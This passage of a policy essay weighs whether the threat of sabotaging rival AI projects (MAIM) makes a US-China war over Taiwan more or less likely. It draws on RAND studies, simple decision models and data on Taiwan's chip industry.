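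They are persuasive about vagueness but less so about time. An earlier red line gives a government longer to react but also produces more false alarms. If the line is early enough to leave a wide margin, ordinary commercial research may cross it, and governments would risk escalation over projects that might never have threatened them.

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier version of a model if something goes wrong. He says that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued more slowly. None of the attacks in those games, including missile strikes, halted AI development. He admits that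 this is a small sample, and the results of a game depend partly on what its designers assume.

If sabotage can only cause delay, he argues, it will not deter a government that thinks its survival is at stake. The threat would have to extend to assets outside AI, replacing deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment, which is more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. That is true, but a government considering war needs to know whether the delay will be long enough to keep it safe.

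MIRI's preferred remedy is to draw the red line much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which other governments could monitor more easily. But a red line at chip manufacture would cover Taiwan's factories, and a threat to enforce it militarily would be a threat against the island. Abecassis does not discuss this consequence.

### If covert sabotage stops working

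The milder forms of sabotage may not remain available. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect governments and companies to protect frontier projects much better as the stakes rise, partly by using AI to find and fix security flaws. They add that even states with strong cyber forces have rarely caused severe, targeted damage in wartime. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage became ineffective, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone. A government might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there.

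The danger would arise even if only some countries lost their milder options. A government that could no longer interfere quietly would have to choose between a missile strike and accepting the outcome, while its better-equipped rivals could still wait. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless do not reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot tell whether deterrence or the race is more dangerous.

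Hendrycks and Khoja in effect answer this objection by advising against drastic hardening. Several of MAIM's critics recommend the opposite. Mazarr wants both governments to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its own. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

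Mazarr's proposal makes sense if AI progress is gradual. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one country control over the others. A rival would then have little reason to attack, and good defences would discourage it further. If he is wrong and one country suddenly pulls ahead, the same defences would deprive China of its options short of war just when it was most afraid. Mazarr accepts that crossing a single profound threshold could change leaders' calculations, but thinks the evidence of gradual progress will probably calm them.

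### How the experts rate the danger

In his review, Delaney divides the argument for MAIM into three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China would fear disempowerment, a 60% chance that a fearful China would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. He finds the strategic logic for such attacks strong, but thinks China might find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin them.

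Multiplying Delaney's estimates gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it slows AI development in the way Hendrycks and colleagues expect. The estimates also imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Delaney does not draw attention to this second figure, and it is not an estimate of the chance of war, since the United States might rebuild and carry on. But on his numbers, the dangerous outcome is about two-thirds as likely as the one MAIM's supporters want.

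Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four possible futures and rate the risk of war in each. They rate it high in a world of mutual sabotage threats, medium if governments continue to leave AI mostly to private companies, and low if countries agree to halt dangerous AI. This gives the added-trigger objection some support, because it suggests that sabotage threats are more dangerous than the present arrangement. But they rate the risk just as high if an American government project races for global dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that the race is the right comparison, since MAIM is for a world in which somebody is racing. The ratings are also broad judgements by two MIRI researchers who favour a halt and say they are unsure how stable a sabotage regime would be.

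### How a maiming attack could become a war over Taiwan

None of these writers explains every step by which an attack on an AI project could lead to a war over Taiwan. It could happen in at least three ways, each of which requires inferring a step.

One way sabotage could lead to war is through retaliation against assets outside AI. Hendrycks and colleagues place threats of such retaliation at the top of their escalation ladder, and Abecassis expects ineffective sabotage to push governments towards it. The idea that they would choose Taiwan is an inference. If the United States sabotaged a Chinese project, Beijing might blockade the island because that would hurt Washington without an attack on American soil. If China sabotaged an American project, the United States might send more weapons or troops to Taiwan. American officials could regard this as restrained, while Chinese leaders might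 see a reason to invade before the island's defences improved.

Sabotage could also lead to war if a mild attack fails and a harsher one follows. The escalation ladder runs in this order, and Barnett and Scher include the destruction of chip supply chains among the more extreme forms of sabotage. They do not name Taiwan, but an attack on America's supply of advanced chips would be hard to carry out anywhere else. Delaney gives a reason China might prefer such an attack to a strike on American data centres. China apparently cannot launch a long-range missile at the United States that Americans would know was not nuclear, but its shorter-range conventional forces can reach Taiwan. A blockade or an attack on the island could therefore look like the safer way to escalate, even though it might bring the United States into a war.

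The third is misinterpretation. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a government could mistake a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a general war, and Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely integrated with economic and military power. Applying this to Taiwan is again an inference. During a crisis in the strait, American commanders might interpret Chinese sabotage of a large data centre as an attempt to weaken them before an invasion, and Chinese commanders could interpret American sabotage as preparation to intervene. Rendall and colleagues describe a related danger, in which a country enters a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks have compromised it. Both sides might then expect to win.

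Misinterpretation seems the most plausible of the three, because it doesn't require anyone to decide that AI is worth a war over Taiwan. It requires only that sabotage be discovered during a crisis, which could begin for reasons unrelated to AI.

### A simple model of waiting, sabotage and war

Whether the option of sabotage makes war more or less likely depends on what a government would have done without it. A small model with invented numbers shows how. Take a government that fears a rival's AI project and has three choices:

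- It can wait. Its expected loss is *pL*, where *p* is the chance that the project leads to domination by the rival and *L* is how bad that would be.
- It can fight a war that ends the project, at a loss of *W*.
- It can sabotage the project. Its expected loss is *S* + *qW* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*)*pL*, where *S* is the cost of the operation, *q* is the chance that it escalates to war, and *e* is the share of the threat that it removes if it does not escalate.

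Suppose a government assigns a loss of 100 to being dominated, 30 to war and 2 to the sabotage operation itself, and let *p* be the probability that waiting ends in domination. Sabotage has a 20% chance of escalating to war and otherwise removes 60% of the threat. Its expected loss is then 8 + 32*p*, compared with 100*p* for waiting and 30 for war. Sabotage is the best option when *p* is between about 0.12 and 0.69, with waiting better below that range and war better above it. Without the option of sabotage, the government would wait if *p* were below 0.30 and fight if it were higher.

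| Chance of domination (*p*) | Choice without sabotage | Choice with sabotage | Effect on the chance of war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.12 | Wait | Wait | None |
| 0.12 to 0.30 | Wait | Sabotage | Rises from 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.30 to 0.69 | Fight | Sabotage | Falls from 1 to 0.2 |
| Above 0.69 | Fight | Fight | None |

The substitution claim holds when a government puts *p* between 0.30 and 0.69, because sabotage replaces a certain war with a 20% chance of one. The added-trigger objection holds when it puts *p* between 0.12 and 0.30, because a government that would have stayed at peace now runs a 20% risk of war. Since the 80-point reduction is four times the 20-point increase, the option of sabotage lowers the overall risk of war only if *p* is more than a quarter as likely to fall in the higher range as in the lower one. For example, if *p* has a 50% chance of being in the lower range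 and a 10% chance of being in the higher one, sabotage adds 10 percentage points of war risk and removes 8.

If sabotage has a 50% chance of escalating, the government uses it only when *p* is between about 0.21 and 0.65. Within that range, sabotage raises the risk of war by 0.5 when *p* is below 0.30 and lowers it by 0.5 when *p* is above 0.30. The option therefore helps only if *p* is more likely to fall in the upper part of the range than in the lower part. Delaney's estimate that the United States would refuse to back down 40% of the time gives a rough upper bound for *q* in the Chinese case, if war could follow only from a refusal. At that value, the upper part would have to be more than two-thirds as likely as the lower part.

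The loss from war matters even more. A loss of 30 is low for a war between nuclear powers. If the loss is 90 and the other values stay the same, a government without sabotage would not go to war until *p* reached 0.90, while a government with it would start sabotage at about 0.29. Between those thresholds, sabotage would add a 20% chance of war, and it would replace a war only above 0.90. This is probably the best argument for the added-trigger objection, although a victim that feared war that much might also be less likely to escalate.

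If better defences mean that sabotage removes only 20% of the threat, and war again costs 30, the government uses sabotage only between about 0.22 and 0.34. That would reduce unnecessary attacks, but sabotage would replace war only between 0.30 and 0.34. Mazarr's advice to harden AI projects is therefore good if leaders are usually only moderately worried, but riskier if they are often close to choosing war. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree enormously about how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and colleagues near one extreme and a RAND study by Burdette and colleagues near the other.

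### What the model leaves out

The model is unfair to MAIM in one important respect, because it counts only sabotage that someone carries out. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat will be enough. Suppose a government puts *p* at 0.5 and would fight if it could not use sabotage. If the threat persuades its rival to slow down, and this lowers *p* to 0.1, the government waits and neither side attacks. The risk of war falls to zero rather than to 0.2. MAIM's supporters and critics disagree most about how often this would happen.

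On the other hand, the model allows for only one attack. If the targeted project recovers, the rival may need to attack again, and three attacks that each had a 20% chance of escalating would lead to war almost half the time. Barnett and Scher ask whether sabotage could be repeated, since the victim can defend against a method once it has been used. The risk could also fall with each attack as rivals get used to low-level interference, as in the exercises that Abecassis describes, or rise if each failure prompts something more violent.

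The model also leaves out the rival's choices, which could reverse the result. In Schram's theory of limited attacks, a government known to be good at them can embolden its rival, which expects a limited response and so takes more risks. His example is Iraq, where the United States answered Saddam Hussein's obstruction of weapons inspectors in 1998 with four days of bombing. Schram suggests that this taught Saddam to expect limited strikes, which made him more willing to keep defying inspectors before the 2003 invasion. Similarly, American leaders might press ahead with a dangerous AI project if they expected China to respond with cyberattacks, even though the prospect of a war over Taiwan would have stopped them. Schram and Yoder reach a more hopeful result in a model where the rising state can limit its own growth to show that it has no hostile aims. The two models differ in what each side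 knows about the other, and it is unclear which better describes the United States and China.

The model also fits Taiwan imperfectly. Seizing the island would cut off future chips but leave the United States with those already in its data centres, so an invasion might not end the American AI project. War is therefore less attractive than it is in the model, and sabotage would have fewer wars to replace. The model also omits unification, a motive for war that successful sabotage would not remove.

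## RAND's study of when leaders would attack to stop or protect an AI lead

Sabotage can only replace a war that someone would otherwise have started, so the substitution claim depends on how often fear of a rival's AI would drive leaders to attack. The most direct study of this is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) from RAND, an American non-profit research institute, which asks whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves or deny them to a rival. It assumes rapid technical progress and examines only the political effects. After considering three scenarios, it concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is relatively more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

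Both findings weaken the case that sabotage threats could protect Taiwan. The first suggests that preventive wars over AI are unlikely anyway, so sabotage threats would have few to replace. The second weakens the case further, because a Chinese attack on the island to slow American AI would be an attempt to prevent a monopoly, which is a less likely reason for war than protecting one.

### What would make leaders attack

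RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables on which the revised analysis rests:

1. the characteristics of the shift in power that leaders expect;
2. how effective the different ways of preventing it would be;
3. how much each of them would cost;
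4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including conflict over excessive demands that it might make once it is stronger.

Leaders are more likely to attack if they believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and more likely still if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Clark adds that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, leaders may feel they have time to catch up. In his view, the risk ultimately depends on whether leaders believe in AGI at all.

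The first and fourth variables determine how much leaders fear what will happen if they stay at peace, and the second and third determine whether they think force would solve the problem. Sabotage affects only the second and third.

In the revised version, the most dangerous case is one in which leaders expect an irrevocable shift that would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them, and also think they can stop it by force without starting a general war. They might then "roll the iron dice". It is hard to see how Chinese leaders could be confident that an invasion of Taiwan would not become a general war, but somewhat easier to see how they might think so about a cyberattack. This supports the substitution claim, since leaders who meet the second condition would look for a limited option first. But it also supports the added-trigger objection, because confidence in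 a limited option is part of what tempts them to attack.

RAND's study suggests making attacks less rewarding by using dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Clark extends the point to power plants and supply chains, which for chips would mean depending less on Taiwan.

### Why the leading state might be more likely to attack

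The revised version keeps both findings but changes the terms. Burdette and Demelash wrote about "preventive war" throughout their original summary, whereas the revised summary mostly refers to "preventive military action" and "preventive attacks". It still describes the probability of war as low, but it now describes attacks, rather than war, as relatively more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly. The new wording allows for a strike that never becomes a war, and a low probability of war does not imply an equally low probability of limited strikes.

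Mazarr, by contrast, uses "threats of preventive war" to mean MAIM, and describes his own proposal as an alternative. If an attack on a data centre counts as preventive war, then sabotage by missile would only replace a larger preventive war with a smaller one.

It may seem odd that the state with the most power would be the more likely attacker, since it has less to fear. The four variables suggest an explanation. A state that already has AGI knows what it can do, and may have better weapons and a weaker opponent because of it. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack a strong rival over a technology whose military effects nobody has yet seen. Made-up numbers show how this could outweigh the difference in what the two states stand to lose:

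| | Preventing a rival's monopoly | Preserving one's own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived chance of a harmful shift in power | 20% | 80% |
| Loss if the shift happens | 100 | 50 |
| Share of the loss that an attack would avert | 50% | 70% |
| Expected benefit of attacking | 10 | 28 |
| Cost of attacking | 30 | 20 |

The state with the monopoly attacks, although it has only half as much to lose. If the rival state dispersed its data centres and this halved the share of the loss that an attack would avert, the expected benefit would fall to 14, less than the cost of attacking. But if sabotage, a more limited option than war, were just as effective and cost only 8, the state trying to prevent a monopoly would attack too instead of doing nothing.

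The United States is ahead in AI, so the more likely attacker in the near future is an American government protecting its lead. It would presumably target projects in mainland China, and the danger to Taiwan would come mainly from China's response. If China reached AGI first, it might blockade Taiwan to keep American companies from catching up. It could sabotage American data centres instead, but it would be doing so to protect its own dominance, which MAIM is meant to prevent.

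### Whether superintelligence could undo nuclear deterrence

How much leaders should fear a rival's lead depends heavily on whether superintelligence could let the rival destroy or block their country's entire nuclear arsenal, its last protection. James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems underlies much of this debate, doubts that it could. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, an international affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

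Fearon argues that AGI would not give a state a reliable disarming first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against its missiles. Both tasks are enormously complex, and nobody could test either under real conditions. The defender could also respond in many ways, such as using decoys, moving its weapons unpredictably, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks or finding other means of delivery. Even a state with a huge lead in wealth and conventional forces therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups to make weapons of mass destruction or subvert societies.

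Rendall and colleagues are less confident that anyone can know this. They compare humans speculating about whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something we cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses, which were once hard to conceive of.

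This reply weakens Fearon's list of countermeasures more than his point about testing. A superintelligence might defeat decoys in a way no human has considered. But a president would still have to risk millions of lives on an untried plan, probably on the word of the system that devised it. That is a reason for restraint however clever the system is. It is less reassuring for the other side, whose leaders would have to count on the president being cautious.

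Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so it also lacks the protection that Fearon describes. Chinese leaders could be certain that nobody would invade the mainland and still fear that American AI would make Taiwan impossible to take. If they thought they had only a few years left to use force, they would have a motive for preventive war even if superintelligence didn't undo nuclear deterrence. None of these works makes this argument about AI, but it follows from the ordinary logic of a closing window. Sabotage could relieve this fear, since slowing American military AI would keep the window open longer.

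The strength of this motive depends on how much AGI would help in a conventional war. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the advantages of developing AGI first are uncertain and easy to overstate. Competing armed forces adapt to each other, which limits what even a perfect intelligence could achieve, and AGI would face many of the problems that already make decisive victory over a great power difficult. Policymakers who accepted this would have less reason to race in secret and, presumably, less reason to attack preventively.

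In an essay in the collection edited for RAND and Perry World House, Karl Mueller distinguishes what AGI can do from what leaders believe it can do. According to the editors' summary of Sarah Kreps and colleagues, the fear that a rival is about to achieve a disarming strike could motivate an attack, even if such a strike is a fantasy. Miles Brundage gives a similar warning. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer, but Brundage regards speed itself as dangerous because it encourages companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security.

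Mueller identifies three broad ways for a state to avert an attack. It can protect its projects so that attacks fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival, for example by sharing technology. He points out that retaliation is a weak threat against covert attacks because the victim may not know whom to punish. The attacker would be obvious in an invasion of Taiwan, so threats of punishment should deter open war better than they deter sabotage. They should also push leaders who have already decided to act towards sabotage, which supports the case for substitution, but only for those leaders.

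### What people do in exercises

No government has yet faced a rival on the verge of AGI, so some researchers have asked people to act out the decision. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises on how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who thought it gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. People facing the same scenario wanted different policies because they held different beliefs about the technology, which fits Mueller's argument. The exercises also suggest that the most worried leaders would be the least likely to wait for careful review.

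An older game, in which players represent governments and technology companies racing for advanced AI, is more relevant to the question about war. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers found that governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. They said this concern had been rising over time. They also found that chip supply disruptions were destabilising and slowed AI progress without stopping it.

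The players' behaviour is weak evidence against Burdette and Demelash's second finding, because the governments they played attacked to prevent a monopoly. The evidence is weak because the game is about a race to transformative AI, so players can hardly dismiss the idea as science fiction, and because no player risks dying in a war. The game probably shows what leaders might do once they were convinced, but reveals little about how easily they would be convinced.

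Game theory can be used to study the race without human players. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyzes several games to find the most likely actions and what each side would gain from them. A simple game of this kind, with invented payoffs, shows how two states could end up sabotaging each other when both would prefer not to. Suppose each gets 5 if neither interferes. A state that sabotages alone gets 8 and its victim gets 1, and if both do it, each gets 3. Each state gets more by sabotaging whatever the other does (8 instead of 5, or 3 instead of 1), so both do it and get 3.

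In this example, sabotage replaces peace. The two states are not close to war, and they would sabotage each other simply because they would benefit. Root later extends his model to risks that accumulate and threaten everyone, such as misuse or loss of control. Those risks could give states a reason to cooperate on preventing the spread of dangerous AI.

The best-known fictional treatment is "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves while the United States and China compete. According to Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the scenario raises the question of whether the two countries could avoid nuclear war if AI threatened to overturn nuclear deterrence, and whether they could halt research together if AIs went rogue. In one ending, safety regulation leads to beneficial AGI, and in the other, the race ends with superintelligent machines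 dominating the galaxy. The scenario illustrates how fear of losing to China could drive the race, since its characters believe they must keep developing more capable AI or lose catastrophically. But these beliefs are invented, so they are not evidence of how likely real leaders are to believe the same.

### Wars over Taiwan that would not be about AI

An AI race could make war over Taiwan more likely even if nobody starts a preventive war. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a race could make a crisis harder to control. Automated weapons would leave less time to decide. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two governments could disagree about which was stronger. Even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make them quick to shoot during a crisis.

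These dangers would arise after a crisis had begun for some other reason, and sabotage would do little to reduce them.

A Taiwan crisis could also come before AI matters much. The online post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that most AI forecasts assume a war over Taiwan would largely be about AI. It argues that there is a decent chance of a conflict before either side takes AGI seriously, citing China's military build-up, specialised invasion barges and landing exercises with civilian ferries. These preparations can be explained without AI. If war came that early, the ability to sabotage AI projects could not have prevented it.

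An article by Burdette, Mueller and two RAND colleagues for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which RAND summarises in a newsletter, considers six ways that AI could contribute to a war. One is preventive war. AI could also give a state new opportunities for aggression, lead governments to expect fewer losses from war, cause upheaval at home that leaders try to distract from with conflict abroad, take military action by accident, or give leaders bad advice. The researchers think none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and other safeguards limit the danger.

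Sabotage threats mainly affect the preventive path. They may also reduce the risk from new opportunities, since a state whose AI projects keep failing has fewer of them. They do not reduce the risk from upheaval or bad advice, which limits their effect on the total risk of war. If the chance of a preventive war over AI is 2% and the chance of a war over Taiwan for all other reasons is 10%, then even perfect sabotage that never escalated would remove only a sixth of the total risk.

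### How quickly leaders' beliefs could change

Defenders of MAIM can accept that preventive pressure is low today. Hendrycks and Khoja expect officials to grasp the danger as AI advances, and a visible intelligence recursion would be much harder to dismiss than a forecast. Rendall and colleagues also think a government would be most likely to risk nuclear war at that point. RAND's low probability estimate could therefore be correct for years and then become wrong within months.

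Some evidence suggests that opinions about AGI can change fast. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. They report that the expected date has since moved rapidly closer, that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and that a few say it has already arrived. Political leaders could change their minds just as quickly, particularly if their own advisers did first.

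Evidence from 2026 suggests that leaders in Washington and Beijing think about the race differently. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is leading China and will stay ahead. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Trump's slogan could refer to markets as easily as to military domination, so it is poor evidence that he believes in a decisive strategic advantage. Still, a leader who thinks he is ahead in a winner-take-all race is closer to the kind of leader the RAND study considers more likely to attack than one who is not yet racing.

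For Taiwan, Beijing's view matters more. If Chinese leaders are not racing to superintelligence, they probably do not yet see American progress towards it as a threat worth going to war over. American rhetoric might change this even without a technical breakthrough, because Chinese officials who hear that the winner of the AI race wins everything may start to consider what losing would mean for China.

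Sabotage could serve as insurance against a sudden change, but having the capability also carries risk if no such change comes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a recursion becomes visible in the next decade, and that this would bring a 30% risk of preventive war, for an overall risk of 3%. If having sabotage available removed two-thirds of that risk, it would lower the total by 2 percentage points. In the other 90% of cases, the capability could start a war through a false alarm or an operation that went wrong. It is worth having only if it adds less than about 2.2 percentage points of risk in those cases (2 divided by 0.9). Sabotage could therefore still be useful despite the low pressure that RAND describes, but there is little room for mistakes while pressure stays low.

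A late change of mind would also affect what leaders wanted to attack. A government that became frightened only after seeing a recursion would feel pressure to attack data centres, because cutting the supply of new chips would not stop computers that were already running. Chinese leaders would feel more pressure to attack Taiwan over AI if they became worried several years ahead, when denying chips could still change the outcome.

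Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to give priority to measures that would help it avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to winning the race or slowing it. Their strategy does not depend on predicting when or whether beliefs will change. They recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled forces. A country that could counter such forces would have less to fear from a rival's breakthrough, and so less reason to attack when one seemed near. If China followed the same advice, it would have less need for sabotage or a war over Taiwan to feel safe.

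## Taiwan's chip plants as a target in the AI race

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argued in August 2025 that the AI race could turn Taiwan's chip industry from a protection against attack into a reason for one. They mention MAIM only in passing, as an example of nuclear-age thinking about AI, and do not ask whether sabotage could make such an attack unnecessary.

### How the silicon shield could become a reason to attack

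A 2026 essay in the online magazine Domino Theory traces the idea of a silicon shield to the journalist Craig Addison. He argued in 2000 that the United States, Japan and Europe depended too heavily on Taiwanese hardware to let China cut off the supply. Taiwanese leaders have sometimes added that China needs the chips too, so a war would damage the Chinese economy.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that advanced AI needs data, algorithms and compute. China has more than 1.1 billion internet users and nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, so its main shortage is compute. American companies such as Nvidia design the best AI chips but rely on TSMC to make them, and that reliance had changed little by 2026. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips of all kinds at more than 90%. A report covered by the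 Taipei Times (2026) found that nearly all of the AI computing power it counted depends on a single Taiwanese manufacturer.

American export controls have weakened the shield since October 2022, because China has less to lose from a shutdown of the plants if it cannot buy their chips. The controls also left the United States more exposed to a shutdown than China. In 2025, according to Domino Theory, China produced AI chips equivalent to about 160,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors, compared with about 4 million for the United States, a ratio of 25 to 1 in America's favor. The American chips come mostly from TSMC's plants in Taiwan. If a war stopped production there, American companies could get only a tenth as many chips elsewhere, and Chinese output held steady, the ratio would fall to 2.5 to 1. The overall American lead would shrink more slowly, because the United States would keep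 the computers it already had.

Worried Chinese leaders might therefore see an attack on Taiwan as a way to achieve unification and make the AI race more even. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that China has already answered American technology controls by restricting exports of rare-earth metals and magnets. They think this leverage may weaken over time, and that Beijing could consider more drastic steps as its fears grow.

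There is little public evidence that Beijing sees Taiwan's plants this way. In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at an influential Chinese think tank, said that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions, but she was not announcing policy. In 2025, the day after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the Chinese embassy posted that a Chinese satellite system covered the science park where TSMC has its headquarters and eight of its fabs. Domino Theory interprets this as a warning about export controls, although the post was formally addressed to Taiwanese separatists.

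### The shrinking window

The motive should weaken as chip production moves out of Taiwan, which might give China what Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call a shrinking window of opportunity. Suppose 95% of American companies' AI chips pass through Taiwan today and 60% will in 2032. An attack would leave those companies with 5% of their supply today but 40% in 2032, so a government that wanted to slow American AI this way would do better to act early.

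By contrast, the military balance is moving in China's favour, which gives Chinese leaders a reason to wait. The reasons to act soon would outweigh this only if those leaders cared a great deal about AI.

By December 2026, TSMC's expansion in Arizona had begun to make Taiwan's plants less important as a target, but slowly. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the company's first Phoenix fab has produced 4-nanometre-class chips in high volume since late 2024 (smaller numbers mean newer generations). TSMC aims to start volume production of 3-nanometre chips at the second fab in the second half of 2027, and of 2-nanometre chips at the third by the end of the decade. It has given no production date for the fifth.

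An AI chip also needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to high-speed memory. Domino Theory reported in early 2026 that most chips from American fabs still had to go to Taiwan for this step. *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026) reports that TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 and plans to open it by 2029. *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026) describes a ten-year agreement with the American company Amkor that should add more capacity. In an emergency, little packaging capacity could be diverted from other products. The research institute Epoch AI finds that the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of the main type, CoWoS, in 2025.

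Taiwan will also remain a larger centre of production than Arizona. In July 2026, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, but chief executive C.C. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company was also building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan. Arizona is expected to have around 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips once the announced fabs are complete, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*.

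These figures support Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's estimate that the United States is unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. They also make sudden panic in Beijing less likely. Wei says it takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of chips, build the capacity and reach high-volume production. Chinese planners can therefore anticipate the change, and no single year stands out as the last chance to act.

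Analysts disagree about whether moving chip production abroad makes Taiwan safer. The Domino Theory essay warns that other countries might then tolerate the disruption of Taiwan's plants, which could tempt Beijing to test American resolve. Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after running a RAND exercise with American officials and industry representatives. They argue that the countries best able to withstand the loss of Taiwan's chips have an advantage, which could help the United States and its allies deter China. In the exercise, the United States never gained that advantage, and the players generally had no good short-term response to the disruption.

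Chip fabs in Arizona weaken the American commitment to defend Taiwan if chips are the main reason for it, but they make the commitment easier to keep if the United States would fight mainly for its alliances and its position in the Pacific. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, argued in February 2026 that American support is older than the "silicon shield", the protection that Taiwan's chip industry is thought to provide. But polls show that most Taiwanese think moving production abroad weakens the shield.

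### How strong the motive is

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not predict a war over chips. They expect unification to matter more than AI, and they give several reasons for Xi to hold back. China has high youth unemployment and a troubled property market, and its armed forces have had corruption scandals and little recent combat experience. Beijing may also think talk of AGI is overblown, since it seems more interested in using AI in areas such as robotics.

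Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, argued in an older analysis that Taiwan's chip industry is a weak reason to invade. Even if China captured the plants intact, it could not keep them running without machines and materials from the United States and its allies. The most important come from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips at scale. This is a good answer to the fear that China would seize TSMC and overtake the United States, but not to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument, which requires only that American companies lose the chips. Defense Priorities also considers the silicon shield a weak deterrent, because Beijing might accept enormous economic costs if it thought it was about to lose any chance of unification.

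China's own use of foreign-made chips is a better reason for doubt. TSMC used to make nearly all of China's AI chips, and it makes Nvidia's H200, the most powerful Nvidia chip that China could legally buy in early 2026. A January 2026 American rule allows Nvidia to sell China up to half as many H200s as it sells in the United States. Nvidia has to certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert TSMC's capacity, and an American laboratory has to test every shipment. Chinese buyers must also tell the American government who their cloud customers are, which may be one reason Beijing has been slow to accept the offer. Beijing had already banned American AI chips from data centres that receive state funding in November 2025.

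Exporting more chips to China would weaken its motive for an attack, because it would have something to lose if the plants stopped and the US lead it might fear would be narrower. But the exports would also help Chinese AI projects, which US export controls are meant to slow. If China made enough good chips itself, it would again have little to lose from a halt in Taiwan, though it would also have less reason to feel desperate. China is still some way from doing so. Huawei, its leading AI chip company, produced roughly 200,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and probably cannot match Nvidia's H200 until late 2027 at the earliest.

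In March 2026, US intelligence agencies assessed that China did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification. They added that Chinese officials recognise a high risk of failure, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had said in late 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. These assessments are compatible because armed forces can prepare for a war that their leaders have not decided to start. Some China experts told The Washington Times (2026) that the intelligence assessment was faulty.

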